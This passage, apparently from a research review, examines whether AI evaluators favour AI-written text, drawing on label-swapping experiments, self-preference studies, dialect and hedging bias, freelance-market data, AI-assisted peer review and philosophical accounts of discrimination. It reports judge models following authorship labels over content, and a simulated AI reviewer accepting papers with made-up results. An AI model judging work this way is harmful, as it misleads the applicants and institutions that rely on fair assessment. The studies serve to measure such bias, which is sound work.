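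Replacing two words with synonyms can't show whether an evaluator prefers AI style in general, because the answer is still plainly AI-written. Testing that would require rewriting a chatbot's listing in a convincing human voice without changing its facts or making it harder to follow. If models then chose the rewrite as often as the original, clarity or content would be a likelier explanation for their preference than style.

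### Changing only the label

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. They paired 30 of these retellings, in English translation, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. People and 13 models chose the version that better matched each style. The versions had no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels. In a second experiment, 14 models wrote and judged the AI versions.

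*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on people, using more ordinary writing. The table shows how often evaluators chose the text that was actually AI-written.

| Evaluators and texts | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, literary styles by GPT-4 | 49% | 30% | 64% |
| Models, literary styles by 14 models | 55% | 40% | 66% |
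| People, literary styles by GPT-4 | 55% | 48% | 62% |
| People, reworded encyclopedia text | 51% | 35% | 68% |
| People, news summaries | 55% | 39% | 77% |
| People, persuasive writing | 51% | 36% | 68% |

In every row, labeling a text as human-written helped it and labeling it as AI-written hurt it. All 13 models in the first literary experiment showed this pattern. It also persisted when the researchers replaced the names Queneau and GPT-4 in the labels with "human-authored" and "AI-authored".

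Haverals and Martin found that models were about 2.5 times as susceptible to the labels as people in their literary test. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, people shifted by 32 to 37 points between correct and swapped labels, about as much as the models did. Models may therefore be no worse than people at ignoring an author label on a news summary.

The label could change the models' reasons as well as their choices. One exercise forbids the letter "e". The human version followed the rule, while GPT-4's broke it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29 percent of the time when it had an AI label and 64 percent when it had a human one. People chose it 39 percent of the time with the AI label and 18 percent with the human one. Some models praised the faulty text for avoiding the letter. Language models are bad at checking individual letters, so they may have relied on the label instead.

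Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, found the same tendency when the models had no second text to compare. Four models rated three AI-written stories in Italian higher when the prompt attributed them to a human than when it attributed them to an AI. The models also gave higher ratings to stories credited to a human and an AI together than to those credited to an AI alone. An author who admits to some AI help may therefore avoid much of the penalty, at least for fiction.

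Experiments can also use labels to test whether a model treats its own work differently from AI work in general. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models scored sets of story ingredients that they had earlier rated about equally. Each set was labeled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Average scores were about 4.9 out of 7 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, whichever model had actually made the selection.

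*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* gave models false identities, and the models then favoured the names, companies and chief executives associated with those identities. In both experiments, models responded more to being told that something was their own than to whether it really was.

The results are less consistent when the prompt names the models. Panickssery and colleagues also swapped labels, and the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed the labels on one set of news summaries but didn't clearly change on another. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), telling the evaluator which model wrote each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8 percent. A model's name may carry information about quality that the label "your own" doesn't.

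### Favouring AI style and human authors at once

The results seem to conflict. With authorship hidden, models strongly favoured AI-written listings and résumé summaries, but in the label experiments they favoured text labelled as human-written.

The blind results for literature explain part of the conflict. Without labels, models chose GPT-4's version 49 percent of the time, so they showed no preference for AI style in that experiment. When 14 models did the writing, the rate was only 55 percent. A preference for AI style in sales copy needn't extend to parodies of Cockney speech, where fluent, conventional prose may be a disadvantage.

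The same evaluator can have both preferences. In the first literary experiment, correct labels cut the odds of choosing the AI version by a little more than half. Without labels, GPT-4's product listings won 89 percent of the time, which is odds of about 8 to 1. If correct labels had the same effect on these listings, to take a hypothetical illustration, the odds would fall to about 3.5 to 1. The evaluator would then penalize the listings for being AI-written but still choose them 78 percent of the time.

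In these experiments, telling evaluators that a text was AI-written hurt its chances. A preference for AI authors should have had the opposite effect, so it is an unlikely explanation for the advantage of AI-written listings. If models recognised AI authorship in blind tests and reacted as they do to the label, that would also count against these listings. Their advantage more likely comes from the prose.

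The label experiments don't show whether the penalty for AI authorship reflects a taste against AI authors. The penalty could come from an expectation that AI stories are usually worse, from human feedback that taught the model that people like to hear human work praised, or from the model treating the label as a hint. The evidence comes mostly from creative writing, where readers often care who the author is. An employer's screening model could react differently to a label on a résumé. The strongest evidence against a taste for AI authors would therefore come from adding labels to the résumé and product tests.

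### Dialect, class and hedging

AI prose may also have an advantage partly because it lacks traces of the writer's social background, as Laurito and colleagues suggested. Models can mark people down for dialect, which is one such trace. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared models' responses to African American English and Standardised American English, using prompts that never mentioned race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Yet the newer models expressed fairly positive views when asked openly about Black people, so asking them about their attitudes would have missed the bias.

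Hiring models also react to subtler features of language, such as hedging. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, gave seven models pairs of interview answers with the same content, one direct and one with hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". The direct answers averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20 percent lower. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6 percent, which is roughly how much higher the direct answers scored.) The models also recommended rejection more often for candidates who hedged.

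The researchers treat this as a possible source of gender bias because women hedge more on average. But the interview study they cite found 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men, a difference of about 9 percent. The experiment compared answers written to include hedges with answers that had none, so its 20 percent penalty is probably much larger than the gap hedging creates between typical male and female candidates.

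It is also debatable whether the penalty is unfair. Someone who says "I think the server is overloaded" may be less sure than someone who leaves out "I think", and an employer could reasonably care about that. Kharchenko and colleagues tried to add hedges that wouldn't suggest a lack of knowledge, but a model given only one version of each candidate has no evidence that the doubt is just a manner of speaking.

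One way chatbot polish could help is by removing hedges. If a chatbot replaces "I think I am good with customers" with "skilled in customer relations", the applicant sounds more certain without being more skilled. Some of the apparent preference for AI style could therefore be a preference for confidence, and a human who wrote as confidently might do just as well.

Social bias is unlikely to explain the whole preference, though. Models clearly favoured GPT-4's versions of scientific abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries, even though the originals are mostly in edited, standard English with few obvious signs of the author's class or dialect. The preference was strongest for marketplace listings, which are less carefully edited and probably contain more such signs. This fits Laurito and colleagues' suggestion but could have other causes.

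A test could separate the effect of social markers from the effect of AI style by comparing three versions of each text: the original, a version in which a human editor has replaced only the non-standard features, and a version polished by a chatbot. The difference between the first two would show the penalty for dialect or second-language English, and the difference between the last two would show what AI style adds. Comparing only the original and the chatbot's version can't separate these effects, because the chatbot removes the social markers and adds AI style in the same step.

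## Field evidence on whether AI-style text predicts quality

Whether an evaluator is right to favor AI-style pitches depends on whether they tend to come with better products, applicants or papers. Testing this takes data on how those products, applicants or papers turned out, as well as on what the evaluator responds to.

### Becker's outcome test

The simplest way to look for a double standard is to compare acceptance rates, a method statisticians call a benchmark test. Suppose a screening model passes 30 percent of AI-style applications and 20 percent of human-style ones. The gap might reflect bias, or the AI-style applicants might be better qualified in ways the researcher can't see.

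Becker proposed looking instead at how the accepted people did afterwards. Gaebler and Goel (2024) explain this outcome test with bank loans in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may have been lending only to exceptionally safe Black applicants.

Strictly, the comparison should be between candidates who were only just accepted. If the weakest accepted AI-style candidates later do worse than the weakest accepted human-style candidates, the bar was lower for AI style, regardless of how many of each kind applied or how good they were on average. This comparison doesn't show whether the bar was lower because of a preference for the style itself or a mistaken belief about the quality it predicts.

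Researchers can rarely identify the weakest accepted candidates, so they usually compare average success rates, which can mislead. Suppose an evaluator accepts every candidate with at least a 50 percent chance of success, regardless of writing style. All the accepted AI-style candidates have a 60 percent chance, while half the accepted human-style candidates have a 60 percent chance and half have a 90 percent chance. The average success rates are then 60 percent for AI style and 75 percent for human style, which wrongly suggests that AI-style candidates faced a lower threshold.

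Averages can also hide a double standard. Suppose an evaluator requires a 40 percent chance of success from AI-style candidates and 60 percent from human-style candidates. If half the accepted AI-style candidates have a 45 percent chance and half have a 95 percent chance, their average is 70 percent. The accepted human-style candidates have the same average if each has a 70 percent chance.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the average includes people who were never near the margin. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example from policing in which white drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10 percent chance will find contraband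 on 75 percent of the white drivers they search and 50 percent of the Black drivers. An outcome test would suggest that the officers searched Black drivers on weaker grounds, although they applied the same rule to everyone.

### Two repairs

Simoiu and colleagues' fix, the threshold test, directly estimates the bar for searching each group. But the same search figures can fit opposite explanations. In one of their examples, officers search 71 percent of "red" drivers and 64 percent of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. These figures would arise if officers discriminated against red drivers by searching them at a 30 percent chance of guilt and blue drivers at 35 percent. They would also arise if officers kept the 30 percent bar for red drivers but discriminated against blue drivers by searching them at 25 percent, as long as guilty and innocent blue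 drivers were easier to tell apart.

The threshold test chooses between such explanations by combining data from many police departments. It assumes that drivers' chances of guilt follow a curve of a particular shape in each group and department, and that the average and spread of each curve depend on one term for the driver's race and another for the department. These assumptions leave few enough unknowns for the data to determine the bars. A researcher could do the same with many employers, but the answer would depend on the assumed shape of the curves. Gaebler and Goel criticise the threshold test for this dependence.

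Gaebler and Goel's fix, the robust test, needs fewer assumptions. It combines the benchmark and outcome tests, and indicates that a group faced a higher bar only if the gate accepted a smaller share of its members and those it accepted did better. Under a single bar, the group with better prospects will normally have both the higher acceptance rate and the higher success rate, so a group that does better despite a lower acceptance rate probably faced a higher bar. They applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

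The robust test can fail if one group is harder to judge than the other, and AI style may cause this. In the earlier example, products had an average quality of 60, and text scores had a reliability of 0.7 for human-written pitches and 0.3 for AI-style ones. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the evaluator has accurate beliefs and applies the same bar to both groups.

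| Bar | Human-written pitches accepted | Average quality of those products | AI-style pitches accepted | Average quality of those products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12% | 74 | 3% | 72 |
| 50 | 88% | 62 | 97% | 60 |

At the high bar, the benchmark test suggests a bias against AI style and the outcome test suggests a bias towards it, so the robust test is rightly inconclusive. At the low bar, the benchmark and outcome tests both wrongly suggest a bias against human-written pitches. Anyone who uses the robust test on an AI gatekeeper should therefore first check whether AI-style applications are harder to judge.

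A more direct method is possible when a machine evaluator scores every application and accepts those above a cut-off. Researchers can then use the recorded scores to compare AI-style and human-style candidates who were only just accepted, which is the comparison Becker's reasoning requires.

### Help that corrects an applicant's own writing

The best experiment on writing help and later performance involves human employers and a tool from before ChatGPT. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, worked with a large online freelance marketplace. In June and July 2021, 480,948 people started signing up, and the researchers gave a random half of them a writing tool for their profile, which serves as a résumé on the site. The tool underlined mistakes, suggested corrections and gave some advice on word choice and tone, but it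 couldn't write a profile from a prompt.

The main comparison covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and got the marketplace's approval. Employers hired 3.1 percent of those without the tool in their first month and 3.3 percent of those with it, a relative rise of 8 percent when calculated from the unrounded rates. In an earlier version of the paper, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 percent for this rise. People with the tool didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the difference probably came from how employers read their profiles. Among people who found hourly work, those with the tool also earned about 10 percent more per hour. There was little sign of bargaining, so employers probably hired a somewhat different set of people.

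Wiles and colleagues wanted to distinguish two reasons why good writing might help job applicants. On the signalling view, careful writing is a sign of a capable worker. A tool that gives everyone careful writing hides that sign, so employers should be disappointed with some of the people they hire. On the clarity view, good writing only makes an applicant's skills and experience easier to see, so help with writing lets employers choose better and gives them no reason to be disappointed.

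After each job, employers rated the worker privately on a ten-point scale. The average was 8.63 for workers without the tool and 8.56 for workers with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employers were also about equally likely to rehire workers from either group. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours the clarity view.

This conclusion rests on averages, and most of the workers in those averages would have found work anyway. If the tool raised hiring by 8 percent and took no jobs from anyone else in the experiment, about 93 of every 100 hires in the group with the tool would have happened without it. The other seven are the ones who show whether the help let weaker workers in. Wiles and colleagues give a formula for the average rating of these extra hires:

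extra hires' rating = [(1 + τ) × rating with tool − rating without tool] / τ,

where τ is the rise in hiring. With the published figures, this is (1.08 × 8.556 − 8.633) / 0.08, or about 7.6. That is a full point lower than the rating of workers without the tool, though the margin of error is about two points either way. The researchers' own calculations make it unlikely that the extra hires were as much as 2.4 points worse. So the experiment is good evidence that employers as a whole were about as satisfied as before, but weak evidence about the people who got work because of the tool.

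### Proposals that a chatbot can write

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened when a tool could write the whole application. Their data come from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for small jobs with a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. The sample covers 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a button for generating a proposal with AI.

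The researchers used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on how well the proposal was tailored to the job, for example whether the worker had read the details and understood the task. The rest depended on general qualities such as relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. Proposals copied almost word for word from the same worker's other applications got no points for tailoring. The researchers also measured the time between a worker's first click on a job and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

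| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a typical rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |

(A typical rise means one standard deviation, and prices ranged from $30 to $250. A five-star job is one that the hired worker completed with the top rating.)

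Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay for a tailored proposal, and it predicted good work, but by 2024 it no longer did. The later sample is much smaller, with 1,659 hired workers against 8,185, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out anything close to the old figure. The time workers spent on an application still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

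The figures cover only hired workers. If employers hired some workers with weak proposals because of other strengths, the link between proposals and good work would look weaker than it was. But employers relied less on proposals in the later period, so this selection probably doesn't explain why the link disappeared.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information at all. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Reputation and the other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so they were little help to employers. Employers therefore chose more on price, and better workers, who tended to have higher costs, couldn't always match the lower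 bids. These are simulated results for an extreme case, not measured changes on the site.

The study shows that the tailoring a chatbot can supply had stopped distinguishing good workers from bad ones. It doesn't show that workers who used AI were worse than those who didn't. An evaluator that still gave a large bonus for tailoring in 2024 would be relying on a correlation that had held two years earlier.

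Human employers on the site partly adjusted. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on the proposal raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30 to 40 percent, but later they raised it by only about 10 percent. A language model that learned from older examples what a good application looks like might not adjust the same way, but Galdin and Silbert didn't test one as an employer.

### When help clarifies and when it hides

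Wiles and colleagues found little sign that writing help hid anything important, while Galdin and Silbert found that AI had eliminated a useful signal. Differences in what the help changed explain much of the disagreement.

A web developer applying for a job might write, "I has build twelve shop site." A tool that corrects the sentence makes her experience easier to see without adding anything that isn't hers, so it mostly removes noise, at least when the job doesn't involve writing. Another developer might skip the job post and have a chatbot write, "I understand that your checkout page has to work with your existing stock system." That sentence used to show that the applicant had spent a couple of minutes on the post, and people who did so tended to do better work. When chatbots generate proposals, employers can no longer use such sentences to identify those applicants.

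The type of work may matter too. Many of the job seekers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment wanted work in writing, design or administration, where good prose is part of the job or close to it. Galdin and Silbert looked only at coding jobs. They found that employers paid extra for tailored applications before ChatGPT, but they detected no such premium for general qualities such as clear English.

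The two studies also differ in scale. Wiles and colleagues gave the tool to half of the newcomers on a site full of established workers, so they measured the advantage of having help that many competitors lacked. They say their experiment can't show how much of the gain came at other workers' expense. Galdin and Silbert observed a whole market in which anyone could use a chatbot.

A chatbot that rewrites a résumé corrects errors and generates new text in the same step, so a preference for AI-style résumés could be partly justified and partly out of date. The justified part may be smaller for a machine evaluator than for a person, because a language model can probably work out what "I has build twelve shop site" means, whereas a busy employer may give up on a badly written profile.

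### Content and form in school essays

Measuring how much of a preference is about form requires separating what a text says from how it says it. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) used a language model to do this for 20,759 persuasive essays by American school students. Trained human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Students from better-off families averaged 3.65 and students from poorer families 2.98, a gap of 0.67 points.

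GPT-4o rewrote each essay in six styles, from very weak to very polished, with instructions to keep the argument the same. GPT-4o also checked the rewrites and discarded those that had changed the content. No human graded the rewrites, so the researchers trained a separate statistical model on the human scores for each group of students and used it to predict the scores raters would have given.

They assume that a score is the sum of a content part and a style part. If every essay goes through the same set of rewrites, the average style is the same for everyone, so any remaining gap in average scores must come from content. The difference between the score of a student's original essay and the average score of its rewrites then measures the original style. By this method, content accounts for 69 percent of the gap between the two groups, style for 26 percent, and differences in how raters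 scored the two groups for the remaining 5 percent.

An ordinary GPT rewrite, with no instructions about level, raised both groups' predicted scores but left most of the gap between them. The groups would therefore rank much the same if all students polished their essays this way, but if only some did, those students would gain points without having better arguments.

When students in the study did their own writing, the correlation between style and content was 0.38 for better-off students and 0.19 for poorer ones. Squaring these figures suggests that style can predict roughly 15 percent of the variation in content for the first group and less than 4 percent for the second. A grader who treated good style as a sign of good ideas would therefore be relying on weak evidence, and much weaker evidence for poorer students. Running all the essays through the same chatbot would remove most of that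 evidence.

The percentages make content and style look easier to separate than they are. Kunievsky and Pertusi measured content with numerical summaries of the text's meaning and style with 355 features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The style measures could explain about 98 percent of what the content measures could explain about scores. The rewrites also sometimes improved the argument a little. One student mentioned the view that teachers should design summer projects so that students can learn over the summer. In the most polished version, the teachers' projects provide "a structured opportunity for summer learning", which is a slightly better reason than the student gave. If polishing often does this, some of what the researchers count as style is content.

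### AI-assisted reviews of real papers

Peer review at machine-learning conferences more closely resembles an AI gatekeeper in actual use. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and counted texts above 15 percent as AI-assisted. The average ratings for ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were as follows.

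| | Human-written review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to all papers, and raised the scores of AI-assisted papers by a further 0.38 points. This additional increase remained after the researchers controlled for research area. At first sight, this is evidence that AI evaluators prefer AI-assisted work in real decisions.

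Human-written reviews rated AI-assisted papers almost a full point lower than other papers. When Sharma and colleagues controlled for paper quality, AI-assisted reviews no longer showed special favour to AI-assisted papers. These reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer who uses AI moves every rating a third of the way towards 6, whoever wrote the paper. The average for human-written papers would rise from 5.12 to 5.41, and for AI-assisted papers from 4.15 to 4.77. Both figures are close to the real averages, even though this imaginary reviewer ignores style.

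The reviewer would still do some harm to people who write their own papers. If their papers are better on average, pushing all ratings towards the middle reduces their lead. Ratings in reviews written entirely by a language model were so compressed that they hardly distinguished strong papers from weak ones. Reviewers who used AI but stayed involved were much less lenient.

The table also provides some of the most direct evidence on whether AI style predicts quality. At these conferences it seems to have predicted worse papers, at least in the opinion of reviewers who wrote their own reviews. They gave AI-assisted papers lower marks for soundness and contribution as well as presentation. But they may have recognised and disliked AI prose, which could have lowered all their marks. The detector also catches only papers with obvious traces of AI, so a paper whose author used a chatbot lightly,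 or edited its output carefully, would probably count as human-written. The result therefore applies to conspicuous AI style in 2024 and 2025, and might not hold for AI help in general.

### A simulated conference

For *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had an AI system write papers on the same topics. To save time and computing, the system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, so the findings in its papers were made up. A second AI system replaced the human reviewers and committee, and accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

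A DeepSeek reviewer accepted 78 percent of the AI-written papers and 49 percent of the human-written ones. In direct comparisons on the same topic, the AI-written paper scored higher 66 percent of the time and the human-written paper 26 percent. DeepSeek models had also written the AI papers, but the pattern also appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing.

The AI reviewer had some ability to judge papers. In a separate check on 100 real submissions, half of which the conference had accepted, its scores predicted the conference's decision 74 percent of the time. This makes its preference for papers with invented results more worrying, because a conference that ran only this check might have decided the reviewer was good enough to use.

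Li and colleagues also asked people to compare 15 pairs of papers. Participants preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 percent of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3 percent, but with so few pairs, that lead could easily be chance. The researchers had also chosen the pairs in which the AI reviewer's scores differed most, where it was most likely to have made a large mistake. The comparison therefore shows that the reviewer could be badly wrong, but not how often this happened.

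In a further experiment that isolates style better, the researchers had a language model polish the wording of human-written papers while keeping their content. When it had polished 40 percent of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the pass mark. That is a small change on a ten-point scale, but many papers score near 6, so it could reverse a fair number of decisions.

In the simulation, the reviewer rewarded AI style even though it didn't indicate better research. That doesn't settle whether AI style predicts paper quality at a real conference, because Li and colleagues chose what the AI-written papers would be like. Real papers written with a chatbot may differ, since most researchers who use one have presumably run their experiments.

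### An outcome test for an AI gatekeeper

None of these studies is an outcome test of an AI gatekeeper in use. People made the hiring decisions on both freelance sites, and human raters scored the school essays. Conference reviewers used AI, but the measure of a paper's quality was again reviewers' opinions, not whether its results held up. Li and colleagues' reviewer made no real decisions.

An employer with a screening model could run such a test if it kept the model's scores and tracked how well the people it hired performed. It would also need a way to identify AI-style applications and a measure of performance that good prose can't influence. A manager's rating might not qualify if the manager mostly sees the employee's written reports. For a customer-service job, the share of complaints resolved would be a better measure.

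The employer would also need many hires. Suppose 70 percent of human-style candidates just above the cut-off succeed in the job, but only 60 percent of AI-style candidates do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the employer would need about 360 hires of each kind near the cut-off. Few employers hire that many people for one job, but a large retailer or a recruitment platform might.

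## When an unequal standard wrongs the writer

An outcome test could show that a screening model judges AI-style and human-style applicants accurately, but not that it treats them fairly. Unequal treatment can come from taste, true belief or mistaken belief, and knowing which doesn't settle whether the treatment wrongs anyone. Someone who buys only novels written by people acts on a taste and wrongs nobody. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, a restaurant owner knows that his customers are racist and that he would lose business if he hired staff of a certain race. His belief is true, but refusing to hire them still seems discriminatory.

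The encyclopedia entry first defines discrimination in morally neutral terms, as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. One way to check whether the trait caused the disadvantage is to ask whether the person would have suffered it without the trait, which is roughly what a paired-text experiment does. If a screening model rejects an applicant who wrote her own résumé in plain, correct prose, but would have passed her if a chatbot had polished the same facts, then she lost the interview because of her prose.

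It is harder to say whether she lost it because she wrote without AI. The entry discusses an argument by the philosopher Lily Hu, who points out that anyone who tests this by changing the trait has to decide what else to keep the same. If the chatbot's version is also clearer, perhaps it should be compared with an equally clear human version. That depends on whether losing for lack of clarity is part of losing for lack of AI, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

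### Disrespect

The legal scholar Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone as a person, which it can do without hostility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, the fault lies in reaching a decision by discounting one person's interests without a good reason, even though everyone's interests count equally.

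A screening model probably doesn't weigh anyone's interests, but the employer who chose it can. If the employer has seen evidence that the model rejects good candidates who write plainly, and keeps using it because replacing it would be a nuisance, the employer gives those candidates' interests too little weight. An employer who tested the model carefully and missed the flaw hasn't disrespected anyone, though the applicant still loses the interview. So whether a mistaken belief about plain writers is disrespectful depends on how the employer came to rely on it.

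Respect also covers a person's autonomy. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, denies that this rules out generalising about people. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, says that respecting a person's autonomy requires taking due account of what her self-defining choices reveal about her. More than twenty years in customer service reveal a lot, and an employer who gives more weight to the words "highly motivated" is open to the complaint that he hasn't taken due account of them. That complaint probably doesn't apply if he treats polish as one weak clue among many.

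Some philosophers object that a person's state of mind never affects whether an act is permissible, only how much we should blame the person. T. M. Scanlon, the most prominent recent defender of this view, makes an exception for discrimination. A machine evaluator raises a different problem, because its rejection is visible but may have no state of mind behind it. If there is none, the complaint has to be about the people who built or chose the model.

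### Demeaning treatment

Hellman (2014) argues in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* that an act wrongfully discriminates when it expresses denigration and the person or institution acting has power over the person affected. This account suits machines better because an act's message depends on social conventions and history, not on what anyone was thinking.

An employer has power over an applicant, but it is hard to see how a preference for AI-style text denigrates people who write their own résumés. Firing a woman for her sex is demeaning because sexists have long used sex to deny women equal standing at work. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be bizarre, but not demeaning in the same way. Penalising applicants for writing their own résumés is more like the surname case, because nobody has used that trait to mark out an inferior class, and in the label experiments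 both people and models tended to favour work labelled as human. It would be demeaning if the model were really reacting to dialect or second-language English, since people have long looked down on others for those.

Critics doubt that a demeaning message matters apart from its effects and the attitude behind it. They imagine a tourist who uses a slur without knowing the local language. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist wasn't careless, it is hard to say what was wrong with using it.

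### Harm

*Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) lists harm as one of the three main accounts of wrongful discrimination, along with disrespect and unequal social relations. Our applicant suffered a setback when she lost an interview, but so does everyone whom an employer rejects for good reasons. If that setback were enough to make a rejection wrong, almost every rejection would be wrong.

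One could instead judge harm by how her life goes overall. If she finds a better job the following week, she may not have been harmed. Somebody else also got the interview she lost, and that person's gain matters too.

Lippert-Rasmussen's earlier work deals with this by giving more weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. It is worse for the model's preference to move an interview from a cleaner seeking her first office job to a well-paid consultant than the reverse. He also stresses that the harm builds up over many decisions. This creates a problem about responsibility, because each employer adds so little that hardly anything would change if one of them stopped. The problem is less serious for AI gatekeepers, because a company whose model screens applicants for thousands of employers can change all those decisions at once.

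Even a large gap between groups might not be unjust on this approach. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that losing out on one benefit isn't unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He adds that justice concerns individuals, not group averages. So a finding that AI users get more interviews wouldn't be enough to show injustice. We would also need to know who lost out and how they were doing otherwise.

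### Standing and freedom

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the three main accounts all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain the familiar cases, and he doubts that any single account is enough. Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality*, recognizes several wrongs from the start. She thinks discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, which happens when it does any one of three things: subordinates them, denies them a freedom they have a right to, or denies them a basic good.

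A subordinated group has less power than others, people take its members' word less seriously, and stereotypes make this seem natural. Ordinary arrangements also help keep the group subordinate. A step at a shop door, for example, suits customers on foot but makes a wheelchair user appear to need special treatment, although the builder has already accommodated everybody else. Moreau calls these arrangements structural accommodations. A model tuned to AI prose could work the same way. Nobody designed it to exclude plain writers, but an applicant who asks for a different evaluator seems to be asking for a favour. Still, Moreau is concerned with groups whose standing is already low, and plenty of people who refuse to use chatbots are doing very well.

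The second wrong Moreau describes, the denial of deliberative freedom, fits better. Deliberative freedom is the freedom to make decisions about one's life without having to treat a trait, or other people's assumptions about it, as a drawback. Moreau discusses a Colorado baker who refused to make a wedding cake for two men because they were a same-sex couple. Another shop gave them a cake for free, but they didn't think this undid the refusal, because it had made their sexuality an issue in planning their wedding. If Moreau is right, being able to apply elsewhere doesn't cancel our applicant's complaint either.

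But nobody has a right to be free of all such burdens. Moreau contrasts two hockey players. One lives in Canada, where so many people want to play that getting into the major league takes years of training. The other can't play in the league because she is a woman. Only the second has a complaint, since the ban rests on other people's views about what women can do and denies her an option that others of equal ability have. A plain writer resembles the first player if employers simply value good prose and everyone has to compete on it. She is closer to the second if the model's scores reflect a false assumption that people who write plainly are worse at the job. Moreau would also consider how widespread the burden is, how much the choice means to the applicant, and what the employer stands to lose.

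A basic good is something a person needs to be, and to be seen as, a full and equal participant in society. A single interview isn't a basic good, but access to work plausibly is. This complaint therefore depends on how many employers use the same screening.

### Injustice the applicant has already suffered

In all of these accounts, what the gatekeeper does now matters. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that the applicant's past matters too. In one of her examples, Aliyah went to a bad school in a poor neighbourhood because the state distributed resources unjustly. She lacks skills that employers want, and an employer turns her down for that reason. The employer has accurate information and didn't cause the injustice, but it has used a direct result of the injustice as its reason and extended the damage from her schooling to her working life.

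Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She counts it as a reason against the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, she uses the same idea to explain why some neutral policies with unequal effects are wrong.

If Aliyah's résumé is plain because nobody taught her to write a better one, a model that rejects her for her writing style compounds that injustice. That would be true even if plain prose did predict slightly worse work. An applicant from an excellent school who writes plainly because she prefers to doesn't have this complaint, even if her résumé has the same wording and the model also rejects her.

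Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that the concern should instead be inequality that follows race, gender or another socially important identity. Such patterns feed stereotypes, concentrate disadvantage in certain communities and deepen stigma, so a society is worse off with them than with the same amount of inequality spread at random. Accurately choosing the best candidates can reproduce these patterns, so Eidelson's objection would apply even to an employer who knew exactly how well each candidate would perform.

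The two views give different answers when bad schools are spread evenly across a population. Hellman still has a reason to object to Aliyah's rejection, since Aliyah herself suffered the injustice. Eidelson's argument gives no special reason to object, because the rejections would follow no social pattern. When a style preference mostly excludes one racial group, his objection applies to the practice as a whole, without anyone having to trace each applicant's prose to her school.

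### The same gate everywhere

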